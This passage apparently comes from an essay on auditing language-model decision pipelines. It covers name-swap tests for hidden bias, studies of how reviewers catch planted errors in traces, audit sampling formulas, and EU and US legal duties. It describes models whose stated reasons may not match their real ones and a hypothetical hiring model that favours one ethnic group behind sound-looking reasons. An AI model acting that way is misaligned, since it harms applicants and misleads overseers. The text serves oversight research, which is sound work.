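Gao and colleagues tested whether the internal words matter to the classifier by deleting the parts of a text where the most heavily weighted one had appeared. In one toxic comment, the internal word "hate" appeared at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the classifier's label to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. Across the six tasks, such deletions moved the classifier in the predicted direction 12.5 percentage points more often than random deletions did. This is causal evidence about the text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the internal word, because deleting "dark" and "shameless" also removed three other internal words.

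*J-Miner* is most useful for suggesting possible faults in a model. If an operator trained an open-weight model to answer the purpose question, and the recovered rule gave "conscious" a strong weight toward "no", the doctor's case would be an obvious one to test next.

### Whether a checkable argument is enough

Cakar and Kristensson (2026) argue in *The Argument is the Explanation* that finding a model's real reasons is unnecessary, since "humans are black boxes" too. People ask an official for an argument, check its evidence and logic, and then accept or reject the decision without inspecting the official's brain. Cakar and Kristensson would apply the same standard to machines.

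In one system for risk assessments, several AI agents write a report. The system then breaks the report into claims and classifies whether each claim supports another, attacks it or does neither. It puts known facts in the same network as the claims, which makes claims that contradict a fact easy to spot. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the report.

This argument is strong for a single decision. If the bystander's remark is useful whatever the colour of the light, then "no" is the right answer to the purpose question, however the model reached it. The checking can also go wrong, since the classifier that labels the links between claims reached an F1 score of 0.79, but a person can recheck any link that matters.

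Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees that people need reasoning they can challenge, but denies that an explanation written afterward provides it, because that explanation may have had no part in the decision. He proposes fixing the structure of the reasoning in advance, as a network of variables and probabilities, and using a language model only to supply the values. A person who is refused a benefit could then challenge a particular value or link. Rule pipelines offer much the same advantage, but they also share the remaining difficulty of getting from the input text to the values, a step Leonelli describes as "not a solved component".

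A more serious objection is that a set of decisions can be unfair even if every argument in it is acceptable. Pres and colleagues make a similar point about models that adjust their answers to a user's opinions. Each response may look coherent alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares it with responses to related inputs.

Suppose a recruitment pipeline uses a language model to judge whether each applicant has "relevant leadership experience". There are 10,000 equally qualified applicants, half with names common in one ethnic group and half with names common in another. For 1,000 applicants in each group, the evidence is borderline, such as a year spent running a student society, and a sensible person could answer either way. The model answers "yes" for 600 of the borderline applicants in one group and 400 in the other. Every reason it gives quotes a real line from the résumé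 and supports a defensible conclusion. A reviewer could read all 10,000 traces without finding a bad argument, even though the model answered "yes" for 200 fewer borderline applicants in one group than in the other.

Comparing models with officials does not remove this problem for the argument that traces can be checked. Officials can also give respectable reasons for biased decisions, and detecting the bias requires comparing how they treat similar people. This is more urgent for a model, because one model may handle cases that hundreds of officials would otherwise have shared, and its bias would then affect all those cases in the same direction.

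### Testing for hidden influences across many cases

The direct test is to change only the name on each application and ask the question again. If b applicants lose a "yes" when the name changes from one group to the other, c applicants gain one, and there are n applicants in all, the average effect is

d = (b − c) / n

Suppose the answers to 40 of 1,000 applications change, 30 for the worse and 10 for the better. The net effect is 2 percentage points. Some of those answers would have changed on a rerun anyway, but there is no reason to expect such changes to favour one group. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this lopsided against the second group would occur about once in 900 tests.

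Small tests can easily miss such an effect. If changing the name alters 2% of answers, a test with 50 applications has a 36% chance of finding no change. With 150, the chance falls to 5%. A test works best with many borderline cases, since a name is unlikely to change the answer when the evidence is clear.

A rule pipeline makes the result more useful because the tester can calculate d for each question. If changing the name affects only the answers to the leadership question, the operator knows which definition to tighten. The test can also help an individual applicant. If the answer for that applicant is "yes" in 19 of 20 runs with one name and in 4 of 20 with another, the name influenced the decision, even if the recorded reason sounds good.

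Testing across many cases therefore largely answers the objection for influences that somebody has thought to vary, but it cannot rule out others. For example, swapping names would not reveal whether a model reacts to a postcode, a school or a hobby. Comparing average outcomes between groups can show that something is wrong without identifying the cause, although a gap may also reflect differences between the groups that ought to matter. Tools such as *J-Miner* can suggest further factors to test, at least for open-weight models.

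Removing a known, irrelevant influence is safer than measuring it. Code can replace each name with "the applicant" before any model call, so the name itself cannot affect the answer. Dialect is much harder to handle because it runs through the applicant's sentences. Testing for its influence requires rewriting each text in another dialect without making it clearer, vaguer or more formal, or the comparison will measure those changes too. A pipeline could first have a model rewrite every application in standard English, but the model might drop or distort facts, or treat some dialects worse than others.

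## What human reviewers can detect from a trace, and what the law requires

An audit works only if the people who read a trace notice its mistakes. Researchers have tested whether reviewers notice mistakes by giving them answers or decisions with known errors, along with different kinds of supporting information, and counting the errors they catch.

### Law students reviewing default judgments

When a person sued over a debt never responds, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for this work, which closely resembles a rule pipeline. A language model answers narrow questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of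 the last payment, and supports its answers with quotations that software has located in the filings. A case fails a requirement if it fails any of the questions under that requirement.

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Both groups had the case files and the same list of seven requirements. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. The table shows percentage accuracy on four of the requirements.

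| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Balance owed | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Request matches complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |

The assistant alone beat the unaided students on all seven requirements, so the aided students could have gained most of this accuracy by copying its answers. On the date of last payment, copying would have gained 9 of the 10 points. The aided students evidently did more than copy, because they corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some mistakes on cases that unaided students got right. The unaided group saw neither answers nor quotations, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the rationale from the benefit of seeing accurate answers.

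Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment entirely. Unaided students rejected 8 of these, and assisted students rejected 9. The assistant made a bigger difference when the creditor had requested more than the complaint allowed. Unaided students caught 11 of 18 such defects, and assisted students caught 17.

### Source passages and written explanations

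In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of supporting information. They asked 162 people to check answers that a model had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw only a model's explanation of the answer.

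| Reviewers saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 98% | 40% |

The last two columns are approximations derived from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates. People who read explanations were the fastest but missed more than half of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. These readers accepted nearly all the right answers, so their overall accuracy was 80.8%, not significantly below the 85.7% of people who had the full article.

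The experiment probably overstates the harm of explanations in general. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, although some of its explanations contradicted the wrong answers they were meant to support. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, which made the explanations seem more independent than they were. Still, the result is a good reason for a rule pipeline to show reviewers the source passage before the model's reason. The passage should include the surrounding text, because the model that gave the answer also chose the quotation.

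Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems too difficult for them to check easily, with AI answers, half of them wrong. People who saw the model's reasoning accepted 75.0% of the right answers, compared with 60.4% for people who saw no explanation. The two groups accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate (54.0% with the reasoning and 54.2% without). The paper concludes that reasoning traces make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right, but its figures support this only for right answers.

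Seeing arguments both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 46.9%. Each of these figures is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

A larger study, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), gives better support for showing both sides. In it, 450 people reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and chose the provision of German criminal law that applied. Some had no help, some saw one provision suggested by an AI with a short rationale, and some saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw one suggestion. When it was right, the single suggestion led to faster decisions.

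Two-sided arguments take longer to read, so a pipeline could use them only for its hardest question. A reviewer can decide whether a statement was "made out of court" by reading a passage. When the question is the purpose of the bystander's remark, the pipeline might show the reviewer the best case for "yes" and the best case for "no", without selecting either in advance.

### Formats that people like

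People's opinions of a format are a poor guide to how well it helps them find errors. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) gave 80 people solutions to mathematics problems, and half the solutions were wrong. One group saw ordinary step-by-step text. The other saw self-contained steps, each with a labelled goal, premises and result, and links to the steps it relied on. The second group rated its format as more useful and easier to use, but judged 62% of solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the first group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled any benefit.

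Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch when 50 people compared six formats. People located 57.1% of planted errors with the most popular format, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, and 95.5% with plain step-by-step text. Plain step-by-step text also produced fewer false alarms (7.7% against 19.2%), but that gap may amount to only three or four judgements, because each person judged each format once and only some of those solutions were correct. The researchers planted errors in factual questions for only two of the six formats, so the mix of errors differed between formats.

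In contrast, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that structure helped in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They tested 125 students on ordinary text and three interactive formats. Students using the best format, a connected diagram of the steps, judged 85.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for text. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The better evidence is that students identified the exact faulty step, which is much harder to guess, in 85.2% of cases with the diagram and 66.1% with text.

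The length of the text may explain the conflict. The interactive formats kept the same reasoning but put a summary of the problem beside it, so students had less to search through, whereas Schröppel's format added text. A hearsay trace with three short answers beside the testimony is probably closer to the interactive formats, but a trace with a paragraph of reasoning for each of twenty answers would not be.

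Ratings can be misleading about faithfulness too. Palod and colleagues asked people whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 56.5% of the model's own reasoning traces and for 83.0% of the explanations that a different model wrote afterward to defend the answer.

### Contesting a step in Glassbox

A reviewer who finds a mistake needs a way to challenge it. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system that displays a model's stated reasons as an argument map, a diagram of claims and how they relate. In one type of map, claims support or attack each other, each claim has a confidence value, and code calculates the strength of the main claim.

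In one example, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper in one month. The map rates the case for accepting at 40%. The researcher raises the confidence of the claim about their capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, and code recalculates the rating as 52%. When the researcher submits the edit with a note, the model produces a new map that omits an objection about other commitments, and the rating rises to 63%.

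A fixed calculation produces the first 12 points from the edit, much as a rule executor would apply a correction. The other 11 appeared only after the model rewrote the map. The system prompts the model either to adopt the user's edits or to justify keeping its original map, so the model may have responded to a good argument or simply complied. An audit record should store the recalculated result separately from the model's revision.

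Glassbox is a demonstration, not a user study. Nowak and colleagues plan to test whether its maps help people find planted errors. They acknowledge that a map shows the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation.

### What one case can reveal

With one trace and its source text, a reviewer can find a misread passage, a quotation that does not support the answer, or a faulty rule. The example of Martin's nod alone shows that the simplified hearsay rule needs a question about who is offering the evidence.

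Some faults appear only when someone compares many cases. A single trace cannot show that borderline applicants from one group get "yes" less often, or that a model's answers have changed since March. Rare failures also take many cases to find. If a pipeline makes a certain error in a share r of cases, and reviewers catch a share s of those errors, the number of cases they must check for a 95% chance of catching at least one is

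n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − rs)

If an error occurs in 1% of cases, reviewers who never miss it would need to check 299 cases to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Reviewers who catch 74% of errors, like those with the full article in the study by Irons and colleagues, would need to check about 400. Reviewers who catch 40%, like those who saw explanations, would need to check about 750. A format that speeds up each review can therefore lengthen the whole audit if it causes reviewers to miss more errors, because they would have to check more cases.

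### A workable audit

These limits suggest combining several checks:

| Check | Cases | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | all of them | bugs, damaged records, wrong rule versions |
| Random sample | a few hundred | the overall error rate |
| Risk-based sample | cases likely to be wrong or costly if wrong | faults that a random sample would mostly miss |
| Blind re-answering | part of both samples | wrong answers that reviewers might accept if they saw them |
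| Paired inputs | real cases with one detail changed | the influence of that detail |

An operator can realistically replay every stored decision. The risk-based sample could include cases with rejected replies, answers that change on a rerun, and refusals with serious consequences.

The auditor must not simply pool the random and risk-based results. Suppose a pipeline made 10,000 decisions, of which 500 had warning signs. Reviewers check 200 of those and find 30 errors (15%), then check 300 of the other 9,500 at random and find 3 (1%). Pooling gives 33 errors in 500 cases, or 6.6%. Weighting each group by its size gives

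(500 × 0.15 + 9,500 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 1.7%

In blind re-answering, the reviewer sees the text, the question and the definition, and records an answer before seeing the model's. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) shows why this order matters. Reviewers of AI-generated advertisements accepted 75% of an AI judge's findings about how a product looked when they could see them, but only 46% of those findings matched labels that people had made without seeing them. Some of that gap may come from real faults that the blind reviewers missed, since one reviewer's attention faded without the judge's help.

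*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Seeing a model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but did not significantly raise it when the model was wrong. People who answered smaller subtasks without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern, but they were about 8 points less accurate than people with no help on the questions the model got right.

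A blind answer that differs from the model's is therefore a reason to look again, but it doesn't prove an error. The trained assistants who prepared the correct answers for the court study agreed on the date of last payment in only 88% of cases, so Worledge and colleagues used the majority answer of three. Experts can also disagree about whether a rationale is adequate. An auditor can measure how well reviewers detect errors by planting a few known errors in the traces and using the share caught as s in the formula above.

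Worledge and colleagues also tested paired inputs by replacing the defendant's name in 155 cases with names typical of eight combinations of race and gender. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This is reassuring, but even with equal accuracy, the assistant could wrongly clear the creditor's evidence more often for one group and wrongly flag it more often for another. Counting the changes in each direction, as in the name-swap test for job applicants, would show whether this happens.

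### What the law requires in December 2026

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

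A raw trace would probably fail this standard because few customers could follow it. A short rationale drawn from the trace could meet much of the standard, and the rule executor can calculate exactly how changing an answer would have changed the verdict. But the customer's right concerns personal data, which a model turned into the answers. The operator can disclose the question and definition it gave the model, but can't guarantee that the model's stated reason is the one the model used. The operator can also test how changing the data affects the verdict by editing the application and running it through the whole pipeline several times.

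The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main duties for these kinds of system now start on 2 December 2027. In the table, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

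| Article | Duty | Starts | Does a trace meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | high-risk systems log events automatically | December 2027 | largely, if it also covers failures and changes to the system |
| 19 and 26 | providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | December 2027 | yes, if they store it that long |
| 13 | providers give deployers what they need to interpret the output | December 2027 | partly; instructions must also cover accuracy and known limits |
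| 50 | people learn when they are dealing with an AI system, among other disclosures | August 2026 | no; this needs a separate notice |
| 86 | deployers explain the system's role and the main elements of certain harmful decisions | disputable | mostly, but the deployer must also explain what people contributed |

The start date of Article 86 is open to dispute because the article is outside the chapter that contains the logging duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates, which would mean August 2026 for Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the logging duties. A cautious deployer would start preparing now to answer requests.

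None of the logging articles requires a record of why a language model gave an answer. A full trace stores more than Article 12 requires, so an operator could comply with the logging rules and still be unable to tell whether the answer depended on the stated reason.

For decades, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give rejected applicants the specific main reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. The lender cannot just say that an applicant missed a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For consumer loans, the lender must also keep its records for 25 months, much longer than the AI Act's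 minimum.

Suppose a lending pipeline uses a model to classify whether an applicant's income is stable, the model outputs "no", and the rule executor refuses the loan. Code can copy this reason and any other failed conditions from the trace into the notice. The reason is accurate if the model based its output on the applicant's income. If it based its output on the applicant's neighbourhood, both the trace and the notice would give the wrong reason. The lender could look for this error by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the address.
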